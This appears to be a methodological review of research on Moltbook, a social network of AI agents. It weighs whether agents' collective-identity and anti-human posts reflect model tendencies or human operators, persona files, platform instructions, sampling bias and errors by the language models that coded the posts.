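Li's early version supported the timing method with other signs of human involvement. Among owners of the most regular agents, 18.3% had no followers on X, compared with 28.5% among owners of the most irregular. Accounts without followers might be disposable. A score for promotional language, completed tasks and forced talk of being an AI rose from 0.057 for the most regular agents to 0.118 for the most irregular. Li presented the agreement between these signs as validation, but the associations were weak even then. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.11 for the ownership signal.

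In the later version, neither content nor ownership was significantly associated with timing (Cramér's V was 0.04 for both). Li now interprets this as evidence that the signals capture separate dimensions of human involvement. That could be true, but it removes the support that the first version claimed. The content measure may also have become worse, since the later paper says that scoring by a language model was unavailable for the larger dataset, although its methods section says that such scoring covered every post. A worse content measure wouldn't explain why the ownership association also disappeared. Li's author note says that the work took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors.

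### The shutdown as a test

That left the shutdown as the main validation. After the key reset, operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents came back first.

The 36.9% comes from the early version. In the later version, 54.8% of authors are irregular, but the comparison and its test statistic are unchanged. With that baseline, the difference would shrink from about 51 to 33 percentage points, which is still large.

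But the outage could have produced much of the difference. An author who posted before the shutdown and again soon after it has a gap of nearly two days in the record, and therefore a high coefficient. Many of the authors in the overall figure never posted both before and after the outage. Authors who returned early would therefore look more irregular than average even if no human had prompted them.

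Fully automated agents also needed someone to enter a new key, so the test may measure how closely operators were paying attention that day rather than whether they prompted posts. Li explains the high autonomous share from 3 to 6 February by saying that heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did. This contradicts the claim that human-influenced agents returned first, yet Li counts both as support for the method.

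The duration is uncertain too. According to Li's methods section, the site was offline from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, or about 68 hours. Li's introduction gives the start date as 1 February, which would make it about 44 hours if the outage began at the same time of day. The site was also not completely silent during this period. *MoltNet* (2026) lists four datasets with records from 2 February, Gautam and colleagues began collecting comments that day, and Li's own data include 101 comments posted that day by four very active accounts.

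### Tracing six viral phenomena

Li also used the timing classes to trace six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each theme, Li used keywords to find the earliest matching post, looked up its author's timing class, and compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart. Li counted a theme as probably human-seeded if its first author had a coefficient above 1.0 or if its prevalence fell by more than half.

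| Theme | First author's timing | Decline after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human statements | Mixed (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

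Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous author. But only four of the first authors had a timing class, and 15.3% of classifiable authors were autonomous. If timing had nothing to do with starting a theme, the chance that none of the four would be autonomous is about 51% (0.847⁴), and the chance that at least three would be irregular is about 39%. So the result would be unremarkable even if the timing classes were perfectly accurate.

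The first post to match a keyword may also not be the origin of what went viral. The consciousness keywords include "awareness" and "existence", and the anti-human ones include "humans are". The earliest consciousness match, from 28 January, was a post on error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it sophisticated enough to suggest that a human wrote it carefully, but language models easily write posts like this. Holtz counted only 45 posts in the site's first two days, so the first use of such a common word was bound to come from one of a few early accounts, whoever controlled them.

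The verdict on anti-human statements, the theme closest to collective identity, rests only on their decline from 0.43% of content to 0.06%. Human operators losing interest would explain this, but so would a general change in what agents discussed. Casual social posts fell by about 60% over the same break, and five of the six themes more than halved. Li attributes the fall in "my human" to the outage interrupting the platform's suggestions, an interruption that could also have affected other themes.

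The evidence of human involvement is better for particular posts. Li reports that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook. A fabricated screenshot is not evidence about any model. A post in which an agent advertises its owner's product is harder to interpret, because the owner may have ordered the post or merely mentioned the product in the persona file.

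Li's clustering of similar texts also found 118 identical posts reading "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", all from accounts that posted at very irregular times. A classifier searching for collective identity might well count all of them, although the text looks like a bid for upvotes. The irregular timing adds little here. The repetition is better evidence that someone used a template, but it doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the text.

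### How many humans are behind the agents

Two ownership counts seem to disagree about how many agents each person runs. Wiz calculated an average of 88 agents per owner from its figures of 17,000 owners and 1.5 million agents, and concluded that Moltbook was largely people operating "fleets of bots". Zerhoudi and colleagues, at the University of Passau, found 106,916 X handles linked to agent profiles, and only eight of those handles controlled more than one agent.

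Wiz got its average of 88 agents per owner by comparing all registrations with the rows in the site's owner table at the end of January. This doesn't mean that a typical owner had 88 agents writing posts. Registrations were unlimited, so a simple script could create huge numbers of accounts that no one claimed and that never posted. Holtz found 6,159 agents that had posted or commented by 31 January, fewer than the number of owners.

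The Passau team counted handles linked to the agent profiles in a crawl that ran until 9 March. By then the site had many more owners, and the count excludes the unclaimed registrations that inflate Wiz's ratio. But one person can claim 50 agents with 50 X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a biography. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there were "no bot farms", but their data can't establish that.

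Li found signs of shared control. Of 22,020 early agents, 31% shared a base name with at least two others, including 167 called "coalition_node" plus a suffix. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments up to 5 February, nearly all of theirs on that day. When they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Their writing styles varied, so Li leaves open whether one operator or several ran them.

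The number of agents a person owns doesn't show whether that person wrote or prompted a given post, because an owner with one agent may dictate everything it writes, while an owner with 88 may have forgotten about all of them.

### How operators steer agents over time

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, published in September 2026, asked operators what they actually do. The paper studies semantic collapse, the tendency of AI output to narrow into a smaller and smaller range of meanings. It combined three crawls into a corpus of 13.5 million posts and comments from 27 January to 15 June, then selected 30,076 agents that had run on a regular schedule and written at least ten items.

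The researchers converted each text into a numerical vector that represents its meaning. For each week, they measured the average distance between an agent's own texts and the distance from each text to the five most similar ones by other agents. They also compared the agents' writing with human posts and comments on Reddit. Over time, individual agents became more repetitive and slightly more like one another, and they drifted modestly away from the Reddit texts, though a minority of agents stayed novel.

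The team then approached the owners of 50 highly novel agents and 50 more typical ones, and interviewed 11 of them in July and August. All 11 were men, and eight had a background in technology. They had all configured their agents themselves and supplied guidance or source material, though some supplied much more than others. Fifty-three owners of distinctive agents answered a separate survey.

Owners of agents with more varied output cared more about novelty for its own sake, provided material that led in several directions, and revised it when the posts became repetitive. Owners of less novel agents also noticed repetition, but minded it less. Owners whose agents' posts stood out from those of other agents tended to draw on their own unusual experiences and interests. How often owners intervened did not by itself distinguish the groups.

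The study selected agents for regular activity, but the owners it interviewed had still given them material, and some kept revising it. This is a problem for any method that looks for human influence in timing. The agents' posts don't fit neatly into the persona-led category because the human's contribution continues after setup, but a human didn't necessarily order any particular post.

The findings are associations from a small group of owners who could be reached and agreed to talk. The survey had no comparison group of typical owners, so it can show how common these practices are among owners of distinctive agents but not whether other owners do the same. Some owners may also put in more effort because their agents happen to write interesting posts.

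The study did not measure collective-identity statements, but its results suggest that originality is a poor sign of independence from humans, since the most distinctive agents often had the most distinctive human material to draw on. An operator may therefore have less influence on a stock line about "we agents" than on an unusual manifesto.

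## Which posts are read and how far they are independent of one another

Even if agents wrote every post without human help, the naive inference is sound only if the posts a reader has seen are representative of what agents write. Most people know Moltbook from screenshots and lists of top posts, which somebody picked because they were striking. A researcher with a full crawl avoids that problem but still has to deal with spam, missing posts and the possibility that a few agents wrote most of the relevant posts.

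### Reading only the popular posts

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how unevenly attention fell on Moltbook's agents in the platform's first twelve days. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and close to 1 when one account has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts written but 0.992 for upvotes received, and the top 1% of accounts got 97.0% of the upvotes. Arriving early helped, with the first quarter of agents to post averaging 1,692 upvotes each and the last quarter 1.9, although the latecomers also had less time to collect them.

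A list of top posts therefore mostly samples a few early accounts, whose operators may have been unusually keen. It also may not reflect what agents liked. One post had 886,840 upvotes, nearly five times the number of agents that De Marzo and colleagues recorded posting or commenting. Some accounts may only vote, but scripts probably cast many of these votes.

The exact coefficients are uncertain because the crawl may be incomplete. Price and colleagues describe their 20,040 posts as all those from the period, but Xirui Li's dataset has 290,251 posts from almost the same dates. The inequality is unlikely to disappear in a fuller crawl, since the coefficient for upvotes is still 0.786 without the top 1% of accounts.

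To see what this does to a theme, suppose that 1% of posts speak for AI agents as a group, and that each of these is 20 times as likely to reach a reader as any other post. The share of such posts among those the reader sees is:

(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 17%

The reader would think the theme is 17 times as common as it is. The factor of 20 is invented, and the real one can't be calculated from a crawl because a crawl doesn't record which posts people screenshot.

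Cha and Kim (2026), however, did measure comments in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*. They found that posts about outside events attracted 27–60% more comments than other posts, but that strong identity claims brought no additional comments. At least in the spring, agents don't seem to have singled out such claims for discussion. If the claims were over-represented in what the public saw, human readers are the more likely reason.

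### Spam, deletions and gaps in the crawls

Sampling posts at random from a crawl removes the bias towards popular posts, but the result still depends on what the crawl contains. *MoltNet* counts 356,389 token-minting posts on Moltbook on 9 February, 96.0% of that day's posts, which implies a total of about 371,000. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) has only 57,113 posts from that day, and Moltbook later deleted 89% of those, leaving about 6,300. A collective-identity statement posted that day could therefore be one of 371,000 posts or one of 6,300, depending on the crawl.

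Minting posts make up 57.2% of *MoltNet*'s full month of data. A non-minting theme that accounts for 1% of all posts therefore accounts for 2.3% once minting posts are removed. Both figures are legitimate, but comparing one study's 1% with another's 2.3% would make a difference in filtering look like a difference in behaviour.

Deletion can also remove posts that weren't spam. Of the 57,093 deleted posts in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 86.8% matched spam keywords. The other 7,500 or so did not, and a crawl made after the clean-up would lack them. *MoltGraph* (2026) handles this better by storing Moltbook's spam and deletion flags and the times each item first and last appeared.

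In *Behind the Prompt*, 32.9% of posts have the same title and body as another post. Removing duplicates would reduce the 118 identical "Karma for Karma" posts to one. Counting all 118 is right for a study of what readers encountered, but counting one may be closer for a study of how often a model produces such text, since a script could have sent a single text 118 times.

Comments need even more cleaning than posts. De Marzo and colleagues found 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with repetitive comments. These were 0.8% of posts but carried about 10 million comments, roughly half of those the team had stored.

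Gaps in the data matter most when they aren't random. Gautam and colleagues missed most of the 9 February flood because their collector fetches only 50 posts every two minutes, or at most 36,000 a day. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* covers only 78.8% of comments, because the API returns about 100 comments per request and the longest threads could be collected only in part. If agents mostly talk about "we agents" in very long threads, a crawl like this will understate how often they do it.

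### Who makes the identity claims

Cha and Kim's study comes closest to a direct count of collective-identity statements. It covers 202,213 posts by 3,479 authors from 19 April to 3 May 2026. Cha and Kim asked whether news from outside Moltbook prompts agents to make claims about agents as a group.

The researchers used keyword lists to find posts about legal and governance decisions, security threats, and recognition of AI systems' status, such as benchmark results. A language model then checked whether each candidate concerned a real outside event and rejected about half. For comparison, the researchers drew 300 other posts from the same submolts and days. Another language model, Qwen3.5-397B, coded each post on four yes-or-no questions:

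- A, identification: does it refer to AI agents as a group that includes the speaker, as in "we agents"?
- B, commonality: does it claim that agents share circumstances or a fate?
- C, boundary: does it set agents apart from others, such as humans, AI companies or regulators?
- D, norms: does it say what agents are owed, threatened by or obliged to do?

A strong identity claim must meet criterion A and at least two of criteria B, C and D. The rules exclude greetings, role-play, remarks about one agent and its user, and a vague "we" or "our community". They are a better measure than a search for "we", but to exclude role-play, the coder must recognise a persona from the post alone.

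| Subject of the post | Posts | Strong claims | Rate | Share of claims by one author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside event | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 33% |
| Law and governance | 236 | 28 | 11.9% | 46% |
| Security threat | 465 | 20 | 4.3% | 25% |
| Recognition of status | 361 | 21 | 5.8% | 29% |

If all the posts were independent, the higher rate for law and governance would be very hard to explain by chance (p = 0.0001). But only 26 of the 227 authors made any strong claims. Two of them made 44% of the claims, and five made 62%. When Cha and Kim allowed for similarity between posts by the same author, the p-value rose to 0.21. In a separate regression designed for rare outcomes, it was 0.11. The difference may still be real. Without the author who made 46% of the law and governance claims, the rate for that subject would be at least 6.7%, but the remaining 15 claims come from only eight authors.

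Cha and Kim call the leading authors "frame entrepreneurs", a term from the sociology of social movements for the few people who work to present events as matters of group interest. They add that the analogy is loose. Their data would look the same if a few very active accounts had prompts or training that favoured such text.

Strong claims are also concentrated partly because a few authors write most of the posts. The most active tenth of all authors wrote 78.1% of the posts in the period, and one account posted 6,384 times, about once every three and a half minutes. The top tenth of authors in the coded sample made 95% of the strong claims, so claims seem more concentrated than posts, but less so than one would think from the 95% alone. The 201 authors without a strong claim may still tend to make such claims. An author with two posts in the sample and an average rate of 5.7% would have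 an 89% chance of making none.

### Errors by the model that codes the posts

Cha and Kim had planned to check the coding against posts that people had coded by hand. They instead gave 100 posts to a second language model, Claude Sonnet, half of which Qwen had marked as strong claims. Claude coded 97 of them. It agreed with 19 of Qwen's 50 positives and with all 47 negatives, or 68% overall. Two coders with these habits would agree about 49% of the time by chance. Cohen's κ is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the coders achieve:

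κ = (0.68 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.37

Agreement was good on identification (0.72) and commonality (0.70) but lower on boundaries (0.52) and norms (0.41), which require more interpretation. Cha and Kim say the low agreement on strong claims limits what they can conclude.

If Claude was right about the positives, the rate of strong claims falls from 5.7% to about 2.2%. Claims that Qwen missed could raise it again. Finding no missed claims among 47 negatives is still compatible with a miss rate of about 6%, and 6% of the 1,284 posts that Qwen marked negative would be roughly as many claims as the 78 it found. The study's figures are therefore more useful for comparing types of posts than for estimating how common identity claims are, and even the comparisons are less reliable if Qwen makes more mistakes on some subjects than others.

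A third model might not settle the matter. Cha and Kim point out that both coders were trained on text that often discusses AI safety, so they may read the same threat or grievance into a post. Having people code a random sample would be a better check.

Cha and Kim consider the lack of a human comparison the most important limit on how far their results generalise. They suggest applying the same coder to a similar set of posts from r/MachineLearning, a Reddit forum. If people there also responded to court rulings with "we developers" and complaints about regulators, the pattern on Moltbook might be a feature of online discussion of news rather than of AI agents. Cha and Kim also can't verify that all accounts are non-human, or that two accounts are separate, since one system may run several personas.

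### How much information 10,000 posts contain

The jump in p-values comes from a general problem. Statistical tests usually assume that each observation adds new information, but 100 posts by one agent have the same persona file, operator and base model behind them. Survey statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate:

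effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of posts and m is the number of posts per agent. The correlation ρ is 0 if two posts by the same agent are no more alike than posts by different agents, and 1 if each agent always does the same thing. For 10,000 posts by 100 agents with ρ = 0.3, m is 100 and the result is:

10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 10,000 / 30.7 ≈ 326

If 5% of the posts contained an identity claim, treating the posts as independent would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. With 326 effective observations, it would be about 2.4 points.

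More posts from the same agents hardly help. Doubling the total to 20,000 raises the effective size only to 329, whereas keeping it at 10,000 but taking 50 posts from each of 200 agents raises the effective size to 637. The formula assumes that every agent posts equally often. If one of the 100 agents wrote 5,050 posts and the other 99 wrote 50 each, a simple average over all 10,000 posts would be equivalent to only about 13 independent observations. Averaging the agents' individual rates instead would raise the figure to about 319, but the result would describe the average agent rather than the average post.

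The value of 0.3 is only an example, and a researcher would have to estimate ρ for the theme in question. A shared base model is a second source of dependence. If all 100 agents run on the same model, the figure of 326 may be fair for claims about agents on that model, but for a claim about language models in general the agents count as only one case, however many of them there are.

Agents also read each other's posts, so posts by different agents on different models can be related. For example, *MoltNet* found 886 distinct posts discussing the minting flood in submolts that weren't about crypto, and 305 of them were complaints. Complaints also appeared in half of the 60 submolts that discussed the flood without having been flooded themselves. Because one event prompted all 305 complaints, they can hardly be counted as independent evidence that agents dislike spam.

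Comments in the same thread are also not independent of one another. In *MoltNet*, 3.6% of comments were hostile when the original post was not, compared with 13.7% when it was. *MoltNet* calls this contagion, but some of the difference could arise because certain topics provoke hostility in everyone. Either way, grouping comments by author alone would miss the dependence within threads.

### Whether agents change with what they read

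A feed could affect only an agent's next reply or change how the agent writes from then on. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting change in Xirui Li's dataset, using vectors to compare the meanings of posts.

To test the effect of reading, the researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. If the exchange had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been closer in meaning to that post, but on average they were no closer. The result was much the same when the researchers substituted random posts from the same day, and when they compared word sequences rather than meanings.

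They tested the effect of votes by dividing each agent's history into blocks of ten posts and identifying the top and bottom 30% in each block by score. An agent that learned from votes would write its next ten posts more like the top group and less like the bottom group. The team found no more of this shift than when they shuffled the scores at random. They conclude that agents interact without influencing one another, and that an agent's direction seems to come from its model or initial prompt.

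That is fair evidence against a large lasting effect on what the studied agents wrote about, but these agents posted unusually often. The reading test needs at least 40 posts per agent, while the average author in the data wrote seven or eight. An average over 20 posts might also miss a small change, such as an agent picking up the phrase "we agents". And random posts from the same day may have been in the agent's feed too, so the comparison can cancel out any influence the feed had on everybody.

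The null result doesn't show that posts are independent either. An agent may respond strongly to a thread about human oversight and return to its usual topics the next day. That short-lived effect is what matters when counting identity claims during the thread.

### Responses to votes and fit with declared personas

*MoltNet* reached the opposite conclusion about votes. It calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. For agents with the most karma, the share was around 60%, which the paper interprets as evidence that rewards encouraged them to post. But an agent that posts at a steady rate for ten days and has its most upvoted post on day four will also write about 60% of its posts afterwards. This could happen often, since early posts on Moltbook tended to get the most votes. For agents with middling karma, the share was about 35%, which by the same reasoning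 would mean that they posted less after their success.

*MoltNet* also compared posts with the persona each agent declares in its profile. Among 9,214 agents, 71.0% wrote posts less similar to their profile after their most upvoted post, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. *MoltNet* attributes this drift to the upvotes, but in its own data, similarity also fell over an agent's first week regardless of votes, from 0.509 to 0.476. Agents often begin by introducing themselves, which would make their first posts unusually close to their profiles. If minting posts remained in the comparison, the February flood would also have lowered the later scores.

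Neither vote analysis has a baseline with shuffled votes or matched times, so Li and colleagues' null result deserves more weight. The studies' findings could still both be true, because an agent could drift away from its profile without moving towards whatever had won votes.

*MoltNet* used a random baseline to test how well posts fit personas. It paired posts and comments with other agents' profiles and set a threshold that only 5% of these random pairs exceeded. With the correct profiles, 11.03% of comments exceeded it but only 5.83% of posts, so posts matched their own author's profile barely more often than another agent's. However, this tests only the public profile, and the hidden persona file may shape posts far more.

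Votes on Moltbook come from agents' accounts. If a better study showed that agents write more "we agents" posts after such posts win votes, this would suggest that agents perform for one another, not for humans, unless something else in their input connected votes with people. Humans can script votes through an agent's account, and the API doesn't reveal who voted, but an agent that thinks those votes show other agents' approval still isn't performing for humans.

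### Human-like statistics of the whole network

De Marzo and colleagues studied Moltbook as a whole and found several patterns also seen in human networks. A few posts attract huge discussions while most get little attention. The rate of new comments is roughly inversely proportional to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post gets comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. Earlier research had found the same decay on Twitter.

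These patterns are very weak evidence of what any model is inclined to do, partly because they don't depend on what the posts say. If every "we agents" post were replaced with unrelated text but kept its author, time, votes and comments, all of these statistics would stay the same. Very simple behaviour can also produce the patterns. If agents chose threads at random, but with a probability proportional to the number of comments already there, a few threads would become enormous whatever model the agents used. A feed that ranks posts by votes also tends to concentrate comments in a few threads. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the patterns to agents following majorities and favouring popular content.

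Humans and agents produce the same regularities, so these can't distinguish a person from a model, let alone Claude from GPT. The clearest difference De Marzo and colleagues found is in voting. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments, but on Moltbook a discussion ten times as large has only about six times as many upvotes. They ruled out four explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, and left the cause open. It could be something the models have in common, but it could also be a line in Moltbook's instructions or the way the agents' software fetches posts.

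## What the persona file, the platform's instructions and memory contribute

The naive inference also assumes that the content of an agent's posts didn't come from the text in its input. An agent that writes "we agents must look after each other" may have a persona file that describes it as a defender of AI rights, or notes from last week in which it resolved to become one. Li and colleagues found that Moltbook agents hardly change with what they read, and attributed each agent's direction to its underlying model or its initial prompt. They had only the posts, so they couldn't tell which. A researcher has to run agents and change their files to separate the two.

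### Ablating one component at a time

An ablation removes or neutralises one component and leaves everything else unchanged. The easiest way to ablate a persona file is to delete it. In OpenClaw, emptying the file should have much the same effect, because the software skips blank files, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). But deletion also shortens the input, and OpenClaw's default file of operating rules, AGENTS.md, still refers to the persona file, SOUL.md, after it has been deleted.

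Replacing the persona file with neutral text of equal length avoids the change in length, but neutral text is hard to find. "You are a helpful assistant" is itself a persona, and a page about the history of concrete may lead to posts about concrete. The replacement must also stay below 20,000 characters, the default length at which OpenClaw truncates a file.

Suppose an agent makes collective-identity statements in 14% of runs with its own persona file, 8% with a neutral file of the same length, and 4% with no file. Comparing the runs with the persona file to those with no file suggests that the file adds 10 percentage points. Comparing them to the runs with the neutral file suggests that the persona file's particular content adds only 6 of those points, and that the other 4 come from having any file of that length.

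A researcher can also swap files between two agents, which keeps all the text realistic. In this invented example, the percentages are again rates of collective-identity statements:

| | With A's persona file | With B's persona file |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A's model, memory and tools | 14% | 5% |
| Agent B's model, memory and tools | 12% | 4% |

Changing the file moves the rate by 8 or 9 points, whichever agent receives it, while changing everything else moves it by 1 or 2, so the tendency depends mostly on the file. If A's file had raised the rate only in agent A, the explanation would have to involve the combination of the file and the rest of that agent's setup.

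The platform's instructions are harder to remove, because an agent without them doesn't know how to post. A researcher can keep the technical lines about the API and neutralise the encouragement, such as the advice to "be the friend who shows up". In all these tests, the agent should have no permission to edit the files, because OpenClaw agents can change their own configuration and might otherwise rewrite the persona during the experiment.

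### The character that remains without a persona file

A model still has a default character after its persona file is deleted, because its developers trained it to have certain habits of tone, politeness and self-description. An ablation therefore compares the persona with that default character. If an agent keeps writing "we agents" after losing its file, the cause may be the default character, the operating rules, the memory or the platform's instructions.

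In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers let agents spend 30 hours on a virtual island and classified what they did. The researchers reran five agents that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, without SOUL.md and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The persona was apparently not needed for these activities, which could have come from the model or from what the island offered. But a list of activities is a coarse measure, since two agents could do the same things and describe them very differently, and five agents are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

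### The Columbia field experiment

The most direct test on Moltbook itself is *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), in which Wilson, Dang and colleagues at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for one week. A scheduler woke each agent about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. All thirteen had the same heartbeat file, with seven steps: check notifications and answer comments, read the 25 newest posts and pick three, comment on them, upvote, follow agents they liked, post "if inspired", and record the visit.

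One agent was a control with OpenClaw's default files. Four had different persona files, four had different operating rules, and four ran on different base models. The control and the persona and rules groups all used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so differences between base models can't explain the results below.

The researchers chose the four personas to be as distinct as possible. Two were meant to share information freely and two to hold back, and each pair had one cooperative and one competitive persona. They then measured the average length of posts and comments, the number of question marks and disagreement markers per sentence, and how many submolts the agent took part in.

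| Agent | Persona | Words | Questions | Disagreement | Submolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Speaks rarely and cryptically | 9.3 | 0% | 3.2% | 5 |
| Explainer | Unpacks every idea in full | 261.5 | 6.2% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Contrarian | Challenges any consensus | 122.1 | 23.4% | 32.7% | 7 |
| Mirror | Adopts the other agent's tone | 84.3 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Control | OpenClaw's default | 91.9 | 7.8% | 10.8% | 8 |

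Explainer's texts were 28 times as long as Oracle's. This is strong evidence that agents follow their persona files on a live network, where other agents' posts could have pulled them towards a common style. It is weaker evidence of how far a persona's influence extends beyond its literal instructions, because the files partly dictated the outcomes. Under these files, Oracle must not ask questions and should prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph, while Explainer must use headers or numbered steps in long responses.

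Some results followed less directly from the persona files. Contrarian asked three times as many questions as the control, although its file does not ask for any. Explainer asked slightly fewer than the control, although its file requires it to check that others have understood. A persona can therefore change behaviour its author never mentioned, and it can fail to have the effect its author wanted. An agent whose file describes it as "fiercely independent" might well start writing about agents' shared interests without being told to, but none of these personas concerned AI agents as a group, and the study did not measure collective-identity statements.

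### Operating rules and the "no memory" condition

In the rules experiment, Wilson and colleagues appended instructions to AGENTS.md. Agents with high autonomy could post freely and act on their own judgement. Those with low autonomy had to check that each contribution was necessary, accurate and safe, and stay silent if unsure. Half of the agents kept normal memory. The team wiped the other half's files each session and told these agents to treat every session as a fresh start.

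| Agent | Autonomy | Memory | Words | Questions | Disagreement | Submolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | High | Full | 89.0 | 18.6% | 6.3% | 8 |
| Drifter | High | None | 66.2 | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5 |
| Sentinel | Low | Full | 84.5 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4 |
| Ghost | Low | None | 93.2 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 11 |

The differences in length are much smaller than those between personas, and some are the opposite of what the instructions call for. The low-autonomy instructions recommend short responses and caution about joining submolts, but Ghost wrote the longest texts of the four and took part in the most submolts.

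Wilson and colleagues suggest that having no memory made Drifter less expansive and kept Ghost from becoming attached to particular communities. Each explanation fits one agent and conflicts with the other. Removing memory shortened texts by 23 words and reduced the number of submolts by three under high autonomy, but lengthened texts by 9 words and increased the number of submolts by seven under low autonomy. Memory might have opposite effects depending on autonomy, but with only one agent per combination, chance could produce the same pattern.

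### How much the Columbia results can support

The 400 sessions give a fairly good picture of each individual agent. They don't show what a second agent with the same files would have done, since it would have met different threads and received different replies. The agents were also not fully independent, because two from the base-model group got into a conversation. Adding a second control agent would have been an easy way to measure how much identical agents diverge. Even without one, the gap between 9 and 261 words is too large to dismiss, though the gap between 66 and 93 could easily be noise.

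The measures are also superficial. The list of disagreement markers includes "but", "however" and "actually", so an agent that agrees at length but adds many qualifications may score as argumentative. Counting such words is quick and transparent, but it doesn't identify what an agent is arguing for.

A more serious problem is that the prompt that started each session differed between experiments. The control and persona agents were instructed to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the rules agents to engage "per your AGENTS.md operational rules", and the base-model agents only to engage with the platform. The persona results therefore measure the combined effect of the file and a reminder every 20 minutes to follow it. OpenClaw's default heartbeat prompt refers only to HEARTBEAT.md, so a persona may have less influence on an ordinary Moltbook agent.

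The different prompts also confound the comparison between the rules agents and the control. All four rules agents used fewer disagreement markers than the control. Wilson and colleagues infer that the default AGENTS.md makes agents more assertive than the modified versions, but the modified versions contain the whole default text with rules added at the end. The prompts explain the difference at least as well, because only the control had constant reminders of the default SOUL.md, which includes instructions to have opinions and permission to disagree.

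Every agent in the study had a persona file. The control, the rules agents and the base-model agents all had the default SOUL.md, which begins by describing the agent as not a chatbot but "becoming someone". The experiment shows what happens when one persona replaces another, but it can't show what Gemini would have written without a persona file.

According to the paper's abstract, the persona file is the dominant influence on behaviour, but according to its later comparison, no component dominates in every respect. The second claim is safer because how large an effect looks depends on which settings the researchers try. They chose one persona that says very little and another that explains constantly, but none of their operating rules set a length in words. A rule limiting every post to ten words would presumably have made AGENTS.md look dominant.

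### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

Moltbook's staff have run something like an ablation on every agent at once by changing the platform's instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of these files and found six relevant changes during their crawl. They treated the changes as natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes the conditions at a known time. They compared the seven days before each change with the seven days after, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

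| Date in 2026 | Change | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% → 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 → 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the general submolt | Crypto posts there: 24,055 → 4,167 a day |
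| 25 February | Arithmetic puzzle; looser rules on following | All posts: 12,176 → 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | Complete rewrite of heartbeat.md | All posts: 33,868 → 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change agents' behaviour at once, but that agents ignore soft advice until it becomes a step in the heartbeat checklist. If so, a researcher looking for the source of a common behaviour should start with the checklist.

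But hard limits are poor evidence about what agents are inclined to do. When a server rejects an agent's 101st comment, the number of comments falls even if the agent still tries to write more. Soft advice is more relevant to the third premise because it can affect behavior only through the model's response to the text.

There is little evidence that advice works once it enters the checklist. The March rewrite told agents to upvote every post or comment they enjoyed. The share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, which the team reports as a 10.7% increase, but the share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The rewrite also made replying to activity on their own posts the agents' first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days may have been too short to show an effect, or many agents may not have been using the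 new file.

Other events complicate almost every comparison. The January limit came on the same day as the security breach and the shutdown. More frequent visits in February produced more posts, so comments were spread over many more threads. The time to a first comment rose only from 36 to 51 seconds, and agents need not have become less willing to comment.

The limits on new agents were three posts, 20 comments and one new submolt. First-day posts hardly changed, from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent, which is still above the limit of three. Either Moltbook did not enforce the limit consistently or many of the "new" agents had registered earlier. If actions consist of posts and comments, comments fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4. That is far below the limit of 20, so the limit can explain the whole fall only if a few prolific agents had written nearly all the earlier comments. The minting flood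 began the next day, and the number of new agents in the comparison rose from 24,478 to 68,629. By 11 February the crawl contains fewer than 10,000 comments a day. The newcomers may have been a different kind of agent, sent mainly to mint tokens.

Most of the decline in crypto posts in the general submolt appears to have had little to do with the crypto ban. Crypto posts there fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that non-crypto posts fell by 79%, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day.

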